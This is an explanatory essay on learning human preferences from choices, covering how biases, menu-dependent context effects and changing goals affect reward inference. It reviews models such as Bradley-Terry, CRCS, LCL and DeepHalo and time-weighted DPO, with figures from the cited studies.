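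Suppose k is 1, a doughnut is worth 10 to someone and a meal at a vegetarian café is worth 16. From home, the doughnut shop is three steps away and the café five, so the doughnut counts for 10/4, or 2.5, and the meal for 16/6, or 2.7. The person sets out for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnut counts for its full 10 and the meal, still two steps away, for only 5.3, so the person goes in.

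A person's route can show whether a choice came from a bias or a preference. In one of Evans and colleagues' examples, the person walks towards the café and ends up in a doughnut shop on the way, although another branch was closer to the starting point. Someone who wanted a doughnut all along would have gone to the closer branch, unless they didn't know about it or preferred the shop on the way. The learner uses Bayes' rule to work out how probable each combination of preferences, beliefs and impatience is.

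In another example, the person ate doughnuts on two occasions and went to the café once, by a long route that avoided temptation. The learner assigned a 59% probability to the person preferring the café, while a learner that didn't consider temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts. When Evans and colleagues showed the same three trips to 50 people, 54% said the person preferred the café. That is too close to an even split to be strong evidence that people reason as the learner does.

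Agreement with human judges also doesn't prove accuracy, since nobody could check what an imaginary person wanted. The learner treats the value before discounting as the real preference and the discounting as a bias. That is a normative assumption, and someone else might say that a person outside a doughnut shop really does want a doughnut.

### When a bias is useful, and when the wrong model does harm

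Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that a perfectly rational person isn't always the easiest to learn from. The Bradley-Terry model provides an example. Someone who never makes mistakes chooses the coast over the museum 100% of the time, whether the coast is slightly better or much better. Someone who makes occasional mistakes chooses the coast 73% of the time when it is slightly better and 95% of the time when it is much better, so a learner can infer the size of the gap from their choices.

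Systematic biases can help for a similar reason. In a driving simulation with four possible goals, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars in much the same way whatever the goal. A driver who planned three steps ahead also merged, but left the road to overtake if speed mattered a lot. A learner given the number of steps each driver planned ahead assigned the true goal a typical probability of 50% for the short-sighted driver, but only 25% for the far-sighted one, which is no better than guessing. In small random environments, all but one of the types of bias that Chan, Critch and Dragan simulated could, at the right strength, make behaviour more informative than rational behaviour.

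These gains depended on giving the learner the correct model of the bias. When the learner assumed that biased people were noisily rational, it could produce worse estimates than if it had ignored their behaviour. For example, if a short-sighted person passes up a large but distant reward because they didn't see it, a learner that assumes they did may underrate how much they want it. The planning app could make the same mistake about a traveller who had never heard of the quiet cove.

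An approximate model was often good enough to avoid this. In many of the simulations, a learner that modeled the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did better than one that assumed noisy rationality. A learner could do better even if it modeled one kind of short-sightedness as another. Chan, Critch and Dragan studied only simulated people, so they didn't have to discover which biases were present.

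Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how wrong a model of a person can be before it becomes dangerous. Their first theorem shows that, for any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, such as steering angles, a person could behave almost exactly as the learner's model predicts but have a very different reward function from the one the learner infers. To construct this person, however, they had to change behaviour at exactly the actions in the data, and real biases are unlikely to match those actions so precisely.

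Their second theorem excludes such cases. It requires the probability of each action to vary smoothly with the reward, in such a way that an option doesn't lose appeal and then regain it as its reward rises. Under this condition,

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model of the person

The error in the model is the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constant c is larger when the person's actions respond more sharply to the reward. Halving the error in the model halves the limit on the squared error in the reward. Hong and colleagues found that small errors in the model did little damage in simulations or with real people's demonstrations, but they also give a simple navigation problem in which the condition fails.

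The guarantee assumes that the data would single out one reward function if the learner had the right model of the person. It therefore can't help a learner tell a traveller who loves the coast from one who hates it but always picks the worst trip.

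## Do more realistic models of choice learn preferences better?

A learner with the wrong model of people's mistakes can do worse than one that ignores their behaviour, so some researchers have tried to replace the Bradley-Terry model with one closer to how people choose. *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model* (De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the standard model's problem with two sightseeing trips, both with free coffee. Suppose 70% of people choose Paris and 30% choose London. Then a third option is added, the same London trip without coffee. It gives nobody a reason to think better of London, but suppose 40% of people now choose London with coffee.

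These percentages are invented, but the Bradley-Terry model could never produce them. With three options, its formula becomes

P(Paris) = e^(βu(Paris)) / (sum of e^(βu) over all three trips)

The denominator is the same for every trip, so it cancels out of the odds. The odds of Paris against London with coffee stay at 70 to 30 whatever other trips are offered. If the new trip takes a share s of the choices, London with coffee gets 30% × (1 − s), which can't be more than 30%.

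Random utility models in general have the same limit, as long as each trip's utility doesn't depend on the menu. Anyone who ranks London with coffee above both Paris and a third trip also ranks it above Paris alone, so adding the third trip to the menu can't make people choose London with coffee more often.

A planning app that used the Bradley-Terry model anyway would draw different conclusions from the two menus, even though neither city has changed. With β set to 1, the choice between two trips implies that Paris is better by 0.85. If nobody takes the trip without coffee, the choice between three implies that Paris is better by only 0.41.

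### Three ways a menu can change a choice

The London example is an attraction effect, in which adding a decoy, an option clearly worse than one of the others, makes people more likely to choose that other option. *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* (Howes, Warren and colleagues, 2016) describes an early experiment in which 93 people chose between products such as cars, restaurants and beers. Two weeks later they faced the same choices with a decoy added, and the share choosing the option that was better than the decoy rose by nine percentage points.

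Another experiment had people choose between gambles, such as an 83% chance of $12 and a 67% chance of $15, which are both worth about $10 on average. In one version the decoy was a 78% chance of $10, which is worse than the first gamble in both probability and payoff. In the other it was a 62% chance of $13, which is worse than the second gamble in both. In about 20% of these matched problems, people switched their choice between versions, each time picking the gamble that was better than the decoy in both respects.

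In a compromise effect, people favour an option because it is in the middle. For example, if people are choosing between a hostel and a mid-priced hotel, adding a luxury hotel may lead more of them to choose the mid-priced one.

In a similarity effect, a new option takes most of its choices from the option it resembles. Suppose people split evenly between the coast and a museum, and the app adds a second, nearly identical museum. The Bradley-Terry model would give each of the three trips a third of the choices. In practice, the new museum may take most of its visitors from the first, leaving the coast with close to half of the choices.

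### How stable preferences can produce changing choices

Many psychologists took these effects as evidence that people don't maximise any stable value. Howes and colleagues argue that people might maximise a stable value but can't see it clearly. Their argument applies computational rationality, the theory that people maximise utility as well as their limited perception, memory and computation allow.

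In their model, a person has two sources of information about the options:

- a rough estimate of each option's utility, which equals the true utility plus random error
- a comparison of each attribute across each pair of options, which comes out as higher, lower or about equal and is occasionally wrong.

The person combines these with a general sense of what such options are usually like and chooses the one with the highest expected utility. With the gambles, it is hard to multiply 0.83 by 12 and 0.67 by 15 in your head, but easy to see that a 78% chance of $10 is worse than an 83% chance of $12.

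That easy comparison is useful evidence. Suppose you know nothing about options A, B and D except that B is better than D. Without that fact, there are six equally likely orders from best to worst. Only three of them put B above D:

- B, A, D
- B, D, A
- A, B, D

B beats A in two of the three, so the chance that B is better than A has risen from 1/2 to 2/3. You should now lean towards B, although your preferences are the same as before.

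This calculation assumes that D's value is independent of B's, so it doesn't directly explain the coffee example. London has nearly the same value with or without coffee, so learning that it is worse without coffee tells you very little about Paris. The argument suits gambles and unfamiliar products better, because the decoy gives people some idea of how good the other options are.

The full model predicts that the effect would disappear if people calculated utility perfectly. It also predicts that the effect should shrink under time pressure, because people should make more mistakes in comparing attributes, and experiments have found that it does. After Howes and colleagues adjusted three numbers to fit the gambling experiment, the model's predictions were off by about 1.2 percentage points on average. The model also correctly predicted no effect in a control condition, in which the decoy's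 position didn't favour either gamble.

Farmer, Warren and colleagues (2016), in *The Effect of Expected Value on Attraction Effect Preference Reversals*, found that the attraction effect persists when the choice has real consequences but vanishes when one option is worth much more than the other. This fits the theory, since a rough estimate is good enough when the gap is large. It also suggests that the effect is most likely to mislead preference learners on close choices, which are often the ones they query.

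The theory does less well with options that people can see but can't choose. If a sold-out trip is better than the coastal walk, the theory predicts that seeing the trip will make people less likely to choose the walk. One study of gambles found this pattern. But in an earlier experiment with consumer products, the unavailable option made the product it beat more popular in four conditions out of five. In a follow-up with 262 people, 79 reliably showed this opposite pattern, and only 27 showed the predicted one.

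*Learning What to Want* offers a rival account in which value itself depends on the menu, rather than being something stable that people gradually uncover. It proposes testing whether the effect disappears when people see the same options again, as it should if they are learning about stable values, and cites evidence that the effect keeps coming back. This is a problem for theories in which people remember what they learned, but less of one for Howes and colleagues, whose simulated people make fresh estimates for every choice.

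If Howes and colleagues are right, the planning app should infer one utility function from all the traveller's choices. If value depends on the menu instead, the app first has to determine which menu shows what the traveller really wants.

### Turning the theory into a usable choice model

To use this theory, the app would have to infer the traveller's preferences from their choices. It can see the menu and the choice, but not the traveller's rough estimates and comparisons. For every utility function it considers, it must therefore average over all the estimates and comparisons the traveller might have made. For each set of these, it must also average over all the trips that could have led to them, to work out which trip the traveller would think best.

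No simple formula gives either average, so Howes and colleagues divided the possible impressions of three gambles into about 1.26 billion combinations and simulated up to 50 billion samples to fill in a table. They knew the utility function because the gambles had known average payoffs. A preference learner would have to repeat this work for every utility function it considers.

De Peuter and colleagues trained two neural networks to approximate the answers. They generated random menus, utility functions and levels of error, and simulated the impressions a person would have. One network learned to estimate the options' true utilities from these impressions. The other learned to predict which option a simulated person would choose if they relied on those estimates. This second network needs only the menu, the utility function and the levels of error, so it can replace the Bradley-Terry formula.

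The result is called CRCS, for Computationally Rational Choice Surrogate. On choices between three gambles, the first network's estimates ranked the options in the same order as the original calculation about 92% of the time.

Training doesn't necessarily require any human choices. The software uses them afterwards, when it looks for the utility function and levels of error that best explain them. It can try to separate utility from error because the theory specifies what kinds of mistakes people make. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a learner needs assumptions of this kind.

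CRCS doesn't allow one attribute to change how much people care about another. For that, De Peuter and colleagues borrowed an idea from Tomlinson and Benson (2020), in *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice*. Their linear context logit, or LCL, gives each attribute a weight that depends on the average option on the menu:

adjusted weights = w + A × (average attributes of the menu)

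Here w contains the ordinary weights, and A is a table of how much each attribute's average changes each weight. In Tomlinson and Benson's example, a diner cares more about wine and less about speed when all the restaurants are expensive. By my calculation from their figures, the diner would have an 88% chance of choosing a steakhouse over a slower restaurant with better wine if the weights were fixed, but an 88% chance of choosing the slower restaurant with the adjusted weights.

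De Peuter and colleagues added the same adjustment to CRCS and called the combination LC-CRCS.

### How well do the models predict choices?

The researchers tested the models on four existing datasets of human choices. In the hotel data, people chose one of three hotels. In the district data, they chose the more compact of two electoral districts. In the car data, they chose among six hypothetical cars, and in the property data they ranked three rental properties by value for money.

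The table shows each model's negative log-likelihood on choices left out of the training data. Lower scores are better and mean that the model gave a higher probability to the options people chose.

| Data | Bradley-Terry | LCL | CRCS | LC-CRCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 573 | 553 | 536 | 536 |
| Districts | 3,432 | 3,305 | 3,371 | 3,276 |
| Cars | 7,414 | 7,290 | 7,322 | 7,345 |
| Properties | 103,669 | 100,683 | 100,450 | 99,147 |

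LC-CRCS was significantly better than both Bradley-Terry and LCL on hotels, districts and properties. The simpler LCL did best on cars, although its lead over CRCS wasn't statistically significant. De Peuter and colleagues think CRCS had too few menus to train on. They couldn't generate realistic new ones because some of the cars' attributes, such as price relative to income, depended on the person choosing, and they didn't know how these attributes were related.

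The improvements are modest. For hotels, Bradley-Terry typically gave a person's actual choice a probability of about 39%, compared with 41% for LC-CRCS. For districts, the probability rose from about 53% to 54%. The people who collected the hotel and property data designed the menus to produce context effects, so the gains might be smaller on ordinary menus.

CRCS is also harder to fit. LCL has a single best fit that standard methods can find, whereas fitting CRCS or LC-CRCS can get stuck on a poor one. The researchers ran the fitting process up to 50 times from different starting points and kept the best result. In a separate check, the average run of LC-CRCS did no better than LCL on any of the four datasets.

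The realistic models have a clearer advantage when data are scarce. De Peuter and colleagues replayed the recorded answers of 75 people from the property study, letting each model pick the 25 most informative questions for each person. CRCS and LC-CRCS predicted the remaining answers significantly better than the other models after every question. CRCS starts with several context effects built in, while LCL has to learn them from the answers. This matters for a planning app because a traveller might answer 25 questions but won't answer 500.

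### Does a better prediction mean a better estimate of what people want?

A model can predict choices well and still be wrong about people's goals, as the simulated grid experiments by Shah and colleagues showed. The district data allow a partial test with real people, because small groups had also ranked six larger sets of districts by compactness. If a model has learned people's idea of compactness from their pairwise choices, it should produce similar rankings.

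De Peuter and colleagues scored agreement from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. The models' rankings agreed with people's only when the researchers used regularisation to restrict how freely the models could attribute choices to context effects or errors.

| Choice model | Without restrictions | With restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 0.16 | Not applicable |
| LCL | −0.36 | 0.29 |
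| CRCS | −0.17 | 0.62 |
| LC-CRCS | −0.04 | 0.53 |

With the restrictions, CRCS ordered about 81% of pairs of districts the same way people did, compared with 58% for Bradley-Terry. This is the best evidence in the paper that a realistic model can recover preferences better. But without the restrictions, all three context models did worse than Bradley-Terry, and their rankings tended to be the reverse of people's.

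The version of CRCS that predicted choices in the earlier test had no such restrictions. LCL also predicted choices between districts better than CRCS did but recovered the rankings less accurately.

The researchers suspect the trouble came from fitting one utility function to many people with different ideas of compactness. The flexible models may have treated these disagreements as context effects. To prevent this, the researchers restricted CRCS so that it attributed most of the inconsistency to errors in estimating utility and very little to errors in comparing attributes. They tuned these restrictions on one of the six rankings and then included that ranking in the final score, which probably makes the result look a little better than it should. A planning app would also need data for tuning, such as a traveller's ranking of a few trips.

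*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) also distinguishes predicting people's choices from representing how they make them. Its method learns each person's decision rules from data, and the paper argues that earlier combinations of neural networks and cognitive theory are largely uninterpretable. CRCS is a partial exception because its utility weights and levels of error have clear meanings, although its networks are opaque.

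When almost everyone chooses the same option, their choices also don't show how much better it is, just as the choices of a traveller who never makes mistakes don't. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) gives the example of two improvements to a chatbot's response. One fixes an obvious spelling mistake, and the other replaces dangerous medical advice with accurate information. The Bradley-Terry model would treat them as equally important, and CRCS would have a similar problem.

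Developers could also collect other evidence, such as how long people take to answer. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies models that infer a new reward function from a few examples without retraining. It proves that response times can identify parameters that choices between pairs do not determine.

### Three design tasks with simulated designers

De Peuter and colleagues also tested CRCS on three practical tasks. In each, the system asked a designer to choose between candidate designs, then recommended a design based on those choices.

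- **Car crash structures.** The design had five adjustable thicknesses and three objectives.
- **Water drainage networks.** The design had six objectives.
- **Chemical synthesis.** The system recommended ways to make a target molecule, weighing up properties such as cost and the chance of success.

In the crash and drainage tasks, the recommendations improved quickly and were good after about ten questions. In the chemistry task, the system's top suggestions suited the user better than those of AiZynthFinder, an open-source planning program.

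The engineering formulas and the chemistry software came from earlier work, but all the designers were simulated. The researchers gave each one random preferences and levels of error, then used CRCS to generate its answers. The system therefore had the correct model of how every designer chose. The tests show that CRCS can recover preferences from a few answers if people choose as the theory says, but they can't show whether real designers choose that way.

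The comparisons were also limited. AiZynthFinder uses the same goal for everyone, so it isn't surprising that a system that had asked about the user's preferences did better. The crash and drainage tests have results only for CRCS, so we don't know whether Bradley-Terry would have needed more questions.

CRCS also requires every menu to have the same number of options. De Peuter and colleagues say CRCS could in principle score chatbot responses from a list of their features, but this would leave out the work of reading and interpreting the responses.

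### Simpler models of context

Many researchers still use models without context effects. *Agentic-Priors* (2026), which uses language models to help learn a new user's preferences, keeps each user's weights the same across choices. Developers who want a more realistic model that is less demanding than CRCS have several options.

LCL is the easiest to fit and interpret, but the number of context effects grows with the square of the number of attributes. Three attributes require nine numbers in A, and the 21 attributes in the car data require 441. The effects it finds are also correlations, which may not be causal. For example, Tomlinson and Benson found that people who saw more hotels on sale were willing to pay more. The sale signs may have influenced them, but people with different budgets may also have seen different hotels.

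Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019), in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, learned how much each option raises or lowers the appeal of every other. Their method doesn't need a list of attributes, but it would need 89 numbers for ten trips. They also proved that data from menus of a single size can't determine these numbers. If people offered a, b and c choose them 80%, 10% and 10% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that they'd choose a over b about 89% of the time. But if options can affect each other's appeal, the same data is compatible with any probability of choosing a over b. This is a serious limitation for RLHF, which relies heavily on comparisons between pairs.

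Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepHalo*, use a neural network that can represent more complicated effects. It breaks an option's utility into parts:

utility on this menu = own utility + effects of each other option + effects of each pair of other options + …

An attraction effect is a positive effect from a single other option, and a similarity effect is a negative one. A compromise effect is a positive effect from a pair of extremes. The developer decides how many kinds of effects to include. On data about shopping trips around San Francisco, a model with effects involving up to two other options fit the choices almost as well as one with all possible effects.

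The next table compares average prediction scores on two larger datasets, and lower is again better. The plain logit extends the Bradley-Terry model to menus of more than two options and treats utility as a weighted sum of attributes.

| Model | Allows for context? | Travel in London | Hotels on Expedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain logit | No | 0.864 | 2.624 |
| RUMnet | No | 0.683 | 2.578 |
| TCNet | Yes | 0.649 | 2.534 |
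| DeepHalo | Yes | 0.643 | 2.526 |

DeepHalo did best on both datasets. But RUMnet, a neural network that ignores context, achieved about four-fifths of DeepHalo's improvement over the plain logit on the London data, and about half on the Expedia data. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from a more flexible utility function. A developer should try that before adding context effects, because they may otherwise attribute to context an improvement that came from the flexibility.

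Zhang and colleagues don't test whether DeepHalo recovers what people want, and their mathematics shows why this would be difficult. Choices reveal only differences between utilities. When a traveller chooses between the coast and the museum, each trip is part of the other's context. If the total difference is 1, the traveller could like the coast better by 1, or could like it better by 0.5 while the comparison with the museum adds another 0.5. No set of choices can distinguish these explanations, because the traveller never chooses between the trips without seeing both.

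### Giving less weight to biased answers

A developer can also keep the Bradley-Terry model and change β from one answer to the next. Horter and colleagues did this for RLHF. A language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced an annotator's choice. The system then sets

β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − D)))

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to a half, and k controls how sharply it falls. In their larger experiment, θ was 0.4 and k was 30. An answer with a 20% chance of bias gets a β of 0.998, so it counts almost fully. An answer with a 60% chance gets a β of 0.002 and has almost no effect on training.

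This method discards evidence that CRCS is meant to use. If the traveller chose London because of a decoy, a learner using CRCS could allow for the decoy and still learn something about the traveller's preference between London and Paris. With a very low β, the learner would treat the answer as unreliable and learn almost nothing else from it.

Horter and colleagues tested the method on questions designed to trigger known biases. One is the Linda problem, which describes a woman who cares about social justice and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a feminist bank teller. Many people choose the second answer, although it can't be more probable than the first. For each question, the researchers paired an unbiased answer with a biased one and created training data in which the biased answer won three out of four comparisons.

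| How the language model was trained | Unbiased answers |
|---|---|
| No training on these data | 42.4% |
| Fixed β | About 1.8% |
| β adjusted for each answer | 67.6% |

These results come from CogBias, a dataset of about 29,000 cases. A smaller dataset of 205 questions showed a similar pattern. Adjusting β produced 49.2% unbiased answers, compared with about 10% for a fixed β, but the improvement over the untrained model wasn't statistically significant.

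Results on the smaller dataset also showed that the judge has to look at the answer as well as the question. When β depended only on whether a question was likely to trigger a bias, the model gave unbiased answers 9.4% of the time. Lowering β for a whole question also discounts the answers of people who avoided the bias.

The method depends heavily on how well the judge can spot each bias. In CogBias, the share of unbiased answers rose by more than 80 percentage points for each of the 21 biases that the judge could spot at least 85% of the time, but by no more than one point for the four biases where the judge was close to guessing.

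These tests used no human annotators. The biased answer was wrong in every pair, so identifying it also identified the right answer. In a validation test, the judge picked out the biased answer 82% of the time, so the developer might have done better by using the judge to label the data directly.

Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model override people's stated preferences risks paternalism. They defend the method by arguing that it targets errors psychologists have studied for decades. That defence is stronger for probability puzzles than for matters of taste. If the traveller picks the trip with the prettier photograph, the model might classify this choice as a bias even if the traveller simply cares about scenery.

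## What happens when a person's goal changes during learning?

Realistic choice models can allow a traveller's answers to depend on the options offered, but most still assume one set of preferences for the whole session. If the traveller chooses the coast at seven o'clock and the museum at eight, such a model must treat the difference as error. Sometimes it is, but the traveller may also have learned something in that hour or changed their goal for the day.

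### Four kinds of change that look alike

Adding a decoy option can reverse a person's choice without changing their preferences. Even when the options stay the same, a new answer has at least four possible explanations, and how to treat the person's earlier answers depends on which one is correct.

| What changed | Example | What to do with the old answers |
|---|---|---|
| How the person uses the rating scale | The walk drops from 7 to 5 after the traveller sees better trips | Keep the order and adjust the numbers |
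| What the person knows about their own tastes | A visit to an empty gallery shows the traveller how much they have always valued quiet | Keep them, but don't treat them as evidence about quiet |
| What the person knows about the options | The traveller learns that the walk follows a main road | Keep them, but link them to what the traveller believed at the time |
| The goal itself | The traveller decides to spend the day learning something instead of relaxing | Give them less weight or drop them |

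A drifting scale misleads the app only if the app compares ratings from different times. If the traveller's rating of the walk drops from 7 to 5 while the museum keeps an earlier rating of 6, the app will rank the museum higher, even if the traveller would now give the museum a 4. Asking the traveller to choose between the two would reveal the mistake. A developer could check whether new information explains a change by telling some travellers about the main road at the start and seeing whether they change their answers less often than the others.

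Discovering an old taste is harder to distinguish from adopting a new goal, because both can change the same choices in the same way. The app could ask whether the earlier answer was a mistake. Someone who has discovered a love of quiet may say yes, while someone with a new goal may say that the answer was right at the time. But people may misremember what they used to want, and by Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, behaviour alone can't settle the question either.

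The boundary also depends on how much detail the utility function contains. When the traveller hurt a knee in the autumn, a function that scored only trips had to change, but one that also took the state of the knee into account could have stayed the same. Hudson, Charlin and Frejinger (2026) take a similar approach in *Contextual Preference Distribution Learning* by learning how preferences vary with context, though they tested it only on synthetic ridesharing data. A developer who can observe the cause of a change may not need to model time.

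### Designers who change the problem

The best-known evidence that goals change during design work comes from *Creativity in the design process* (Dorst and Cross, 2001), which analysed recordings of nine industrial designers with five to 20 years of experience. Each designer had two and a half hours to develop a litter disposal system for a new Dutch train, and thought aloud while working. When designers asked for information, an experimenter gave them sheets on topics such as materials and passengers' opinions.

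In the 26th minute, Designer 3 thought of replacing the bins with a hole in the floor and asked whether this was outside the assignment. He then realised that the toilets were already a kind of litter system, asked about them, and was shocked to learn that they emptied onto the rails. He made changing this an additional goal. Five design teachers later gave his concept the highest score for creativity and the second-highest score overall, so a system that had held him to his original goal might have served him badly.

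In the 20th minute, Designer 4 noticed that the brief mentioned a litter "system" and expanded the task to include emptying the bins. He later narrowed it again by deciding to keep the existing emptying method. He also dropped an idea for combining the bin with the seat because time was short.

All nine designers read that newspapers made up 40% of the bins' contents and then had the idea of collecting them separately. This idea changed how they saw the problem. Dorst and Cross conclude that creative design is more like developing the problem and the solution together, which they call co-evolution, than like defining the problem first and then solving it.

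The study is small, and nobody asked the designers to choose between options, so it can't show how much a fitted utility function would have changed. Designer 3's new goal may also have come from an old value, since he probably disliked filth before he learned about the toilets. Either way, a preference learner built to compare litter bins couldn't have represented a design that included the toilets.

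Designers may differ in how readily they do this. Kruger and Cross (2006), in *Solution driven versus problem driven design*, classified what the same nine people said. They describe three of them, including Designer 3, as solution-driven, meaning that they spend little time defining the problem and may reframe it to suit an emerging solution. The share of Designer 3's statements coded as defining the problem rounds to zero, so an assistant that listened only for such statements might have missed his new goal. Expressions of uncertainty might be a better signal. *Collaborative Problem-solution Co-evolution in Creative Design* reports that they were associated with co-evolution, which occurred regularly in a team's design work.

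### The cost of remembering and the cost of forgetting

Suppose a designer repeatedly compares two styles of website, A and B. They choose A in 90% of their early answers, rethink the purpose of the site, and then choose A in only 10% of their later answers. With β set to 1, this means A's utility was first 2.2 higher than B's and then 2.2 lower. Given equal numbers of early and later answers, a stationary learner (one that assumes a fixed goal) will infer that the designer is indifferent between the two styles, which was never true.

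If three-quarters of the answers are early ones, A has won 70% of the comparisons, so the system recommends A to someone who now chooses B nine times out of ten. Pooling the early and late answers also makes a consistent person look careless. A developer who repeats questions to find people without a settled opinion might remove this designer's answers from the data.

The obvious remedy is to forget old answers, but this makes the estimate less precise. The standard error of the log-odds, which equal the utility difference when β is 1, is roughly

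1 / √(n × p × (1 − p))

where n is the number of answers and p is the probability of choosing A. At 90%, it is about 1.05 with ten answers and 0.53 with 40. With 40 answers, the 95% interval for the designer's chance of choosing A runs from about 76% to 96%. With ten, it runs from 53% to 99%, so the system can barely tell a strong preference from none.

A gentler method multiplies the weight of every old answer by a number γ between 0 and 1 each time a new answer arrives. The table shows the trade-off for the designer who switches from A to B after many early answers.

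| γ | New answers before the estimate typically favours B | Standard error once the goal is stable again |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 14 | 0.53 |
| 0.90 | 7 | 0.76 |
| 0.80 | 4 | 1.11 |

The best value of γ differs between people because it depends on how often their goals change and by how much, which the developer usually doesn't know in advance.

### Letting the utility function change

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, applied this kind of weighting to language models. They started from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model on comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model. Their version gives each response a reward that can vary over time, and minimises

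sum over all answers of γ^age × (−log of the probability of that answer)

With γ at 0.95, an answer from 20 time steps ago counts 36% as much as a new one. If γ is 1, every answer counts equally and the method becomes ordinary DPO.

Son and colleagues simulated a gradual change by shifting the preferred answers in survey data on global issues from those of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil over 100 time steps. They then tested how well each method predicted the final preferences. Their method was right more than 60% of the time, compared with about 55% for methods that ignored time. Adding the time step to the prompt didn't help much. In other tests the preferences changed suddenly, and the method's advantage was as much as 20 percentage points when the change was large and recent. When preferences didn't change, the method matched ordinary DPO.

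For one of the datasets, Son and colleagues set γ with a formula that included the date of the change, which they knew because they had created the change themselves. A real developer wouldn't know the date, so this test favoured their method. But in a simpler simulation, the final accuracy was similar for any γ from 0.5 to 0.9, so an approximate value may often be good enough. A sliding window, which uses only recent answers, eventually did about as well as their method but needed more training steps.

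In Bayesian optimisation, a developer can make time an input to the statistical model. The model then treats two observations as related if they concern similar designs and come from similar times. With one common formula and a time scale of ten questions, the model assumes that the designer's opinions of the same design have a correlation of 0.61 when they are ten questions apart, 0.14 at 20 and almost zero at 30. Uncertainty about a design therefore grows when the system hasn't asked about it for a while, which makes it more useful to ask again.

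*Time-Aware Latent Space Bayesian Optimization* (Vu, Martinelli and Lähdesmäki, 2026) applied this idea to searching for molecules. Each molecule's score was a weighted mix of two or three properties, and the weights drifted during the search. Across four tasks, the paper's method had the best average rank among seven methods at each of three drift speeds. When the goal stayed fixed, it was competitive on some tasks but didn't consistently beat the best methods that ignore time. A planning app couldn't copy the experiment directly, because each search used about 6,000 numerical scores from a computer. A traveller might answer 25 questions, only picking the better of two trips each time.

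Both methods suit gradual drift better than a traveller's sudden switch from relaxing to learning. Vu and colleagues leave models of abrupt change and hidden-state models to future work. A hidden-state model would infer the traveller's current goal, which the app can't observe directly. Suppose the app's model has a relaxing traveller choosing the museum 10% of the time and a learning traveller 90%. It starts with a 99% probability that the traveller wants to relax, and includes a 2% chance of a switch before each answer. If the traveller then chooses the museum three times in a row, the probability that they want to learn rises to 22%, 73% and 96%. This is much faster than gradual forgetting, and the app can use the old answers again if the traveller goes back to relaxing. But the model needs a list of the possible goals in advance.

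Detecting a change requires less knowledge. The app compares two explanations of the record, one with a single unknown preference throughout and one with different preferences before and after some point. If the traveller chooses the coast nine times out of ten and then once out of ten, the evidence favours a change at that point by about 320 to 1, assuming every probability of choosing the coast was equally plausible before seeing the record. If those counts are seven and three, the evidence is only about 2 to 1. Short records can therefore reveal a large change but not a moderate one, and even a clear result doesn't show which of the four kinds of change occurred.

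### When people are still learning what they like

Forgetting early answers is a poor response to someone who is trying things out, because those answers show what they have tried. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models such a person and a robot that tries to help. In the earlier example of the traveller learning which cafés serve good meals, the traveller asks for a café each day, and the app sees the request but can book a different one. The traveller then finds out whether the meal is good, but the app doesn't.

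If the traveller already knew the best café and only made occasional mistakes, the app could book whichever one they requested most often. The number of good meals lost would stay finite, however long this went on. With a traveller who is still learning, the same policy can keep failing forever. Suppose 50% of meals are good at a familiar café and 80% at a new one. The traveller tries the new café once and has a bad meal, which happens 20% of the time. If they began with no idea how good it was, they now estimate that only one in three of its meals is good, so they go back to the familiar café and never try the new one again. Their consistent requests then lead the app to treat the familiar café as their favourite.

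Chan and colleagues proved that the app can avoid this trap if the traveller most often asks for the café that has served them best so far. The app should usually book the most requested café and occasionally book each of the others, but less often over time. The share of bookings at worse cafés then falls towards zero.

They also trained robots to help simulated people who chose among four options for 50 rounds. The table shows how many more good outcomes people had with help than without it.

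| How the person learns | Robot knows how they learn | Robot assumes they already know what they like |
|---|---|---|
| Usually picks the best option so far, sometimes a random one | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats a choice after a good outcome and switches after a bad one | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Uses Thompson sampling | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options they are unsure about | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Follows a nearly optimal strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

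The wrong assumption made the robot worse than no help for four of the five kinds of learner. Even a robot that accounted for people's learning could do harm if it modeled that learning incorrectly.

The people who gained most from the robot's help switched options after every bad outcome. On their own, they would keep leaving good options because of bad luck, but the robot could always infer from their next choice how the last one had gone. A person who is bad at learning can therefore be easy to help if their choices are informative.

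No real people took part in these experiments, and the options never changed in value. The model covers people who are learning about the options or about their own tastes, but not people who adopt a new goal. It also gives the robot a lot of control, and a traveller who asks for one café and repeatedly gets another may object, even if the meals improve.

### Helping people form a goal

An assistant can also help people work out what they want before it tries to learn their preferences. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a system that does this through conversation. It shows people a few varied examples of an AI agent's behavior and asks whether each is acceptable and why. A language model then guesses which features matter to them and suggests others they might consider. After they reply, they can revise their first explanations.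 Finally, the system asks about an example it finds hard to judge, and a language model uses the whole conversation to judge new examples.

In one study, 21 people defined "respectful" behaviour for an agent picking apples in a shared orchard. Their criteria included whether it stayed on its own land and whether it collected its neighbours' rubbish. One person used only the first of these, while three used seven criteria each. The system's judgements were 68% accurate on average, compared with 59% for a version without the reflective dialogue. In a second study, where nine people considered dilemmas involving self-driving cars, the figures were 65% and 53%. Ordinary neural networks reached 79% in the second study, but they needed 30 labelled examples from each person instead of about six.

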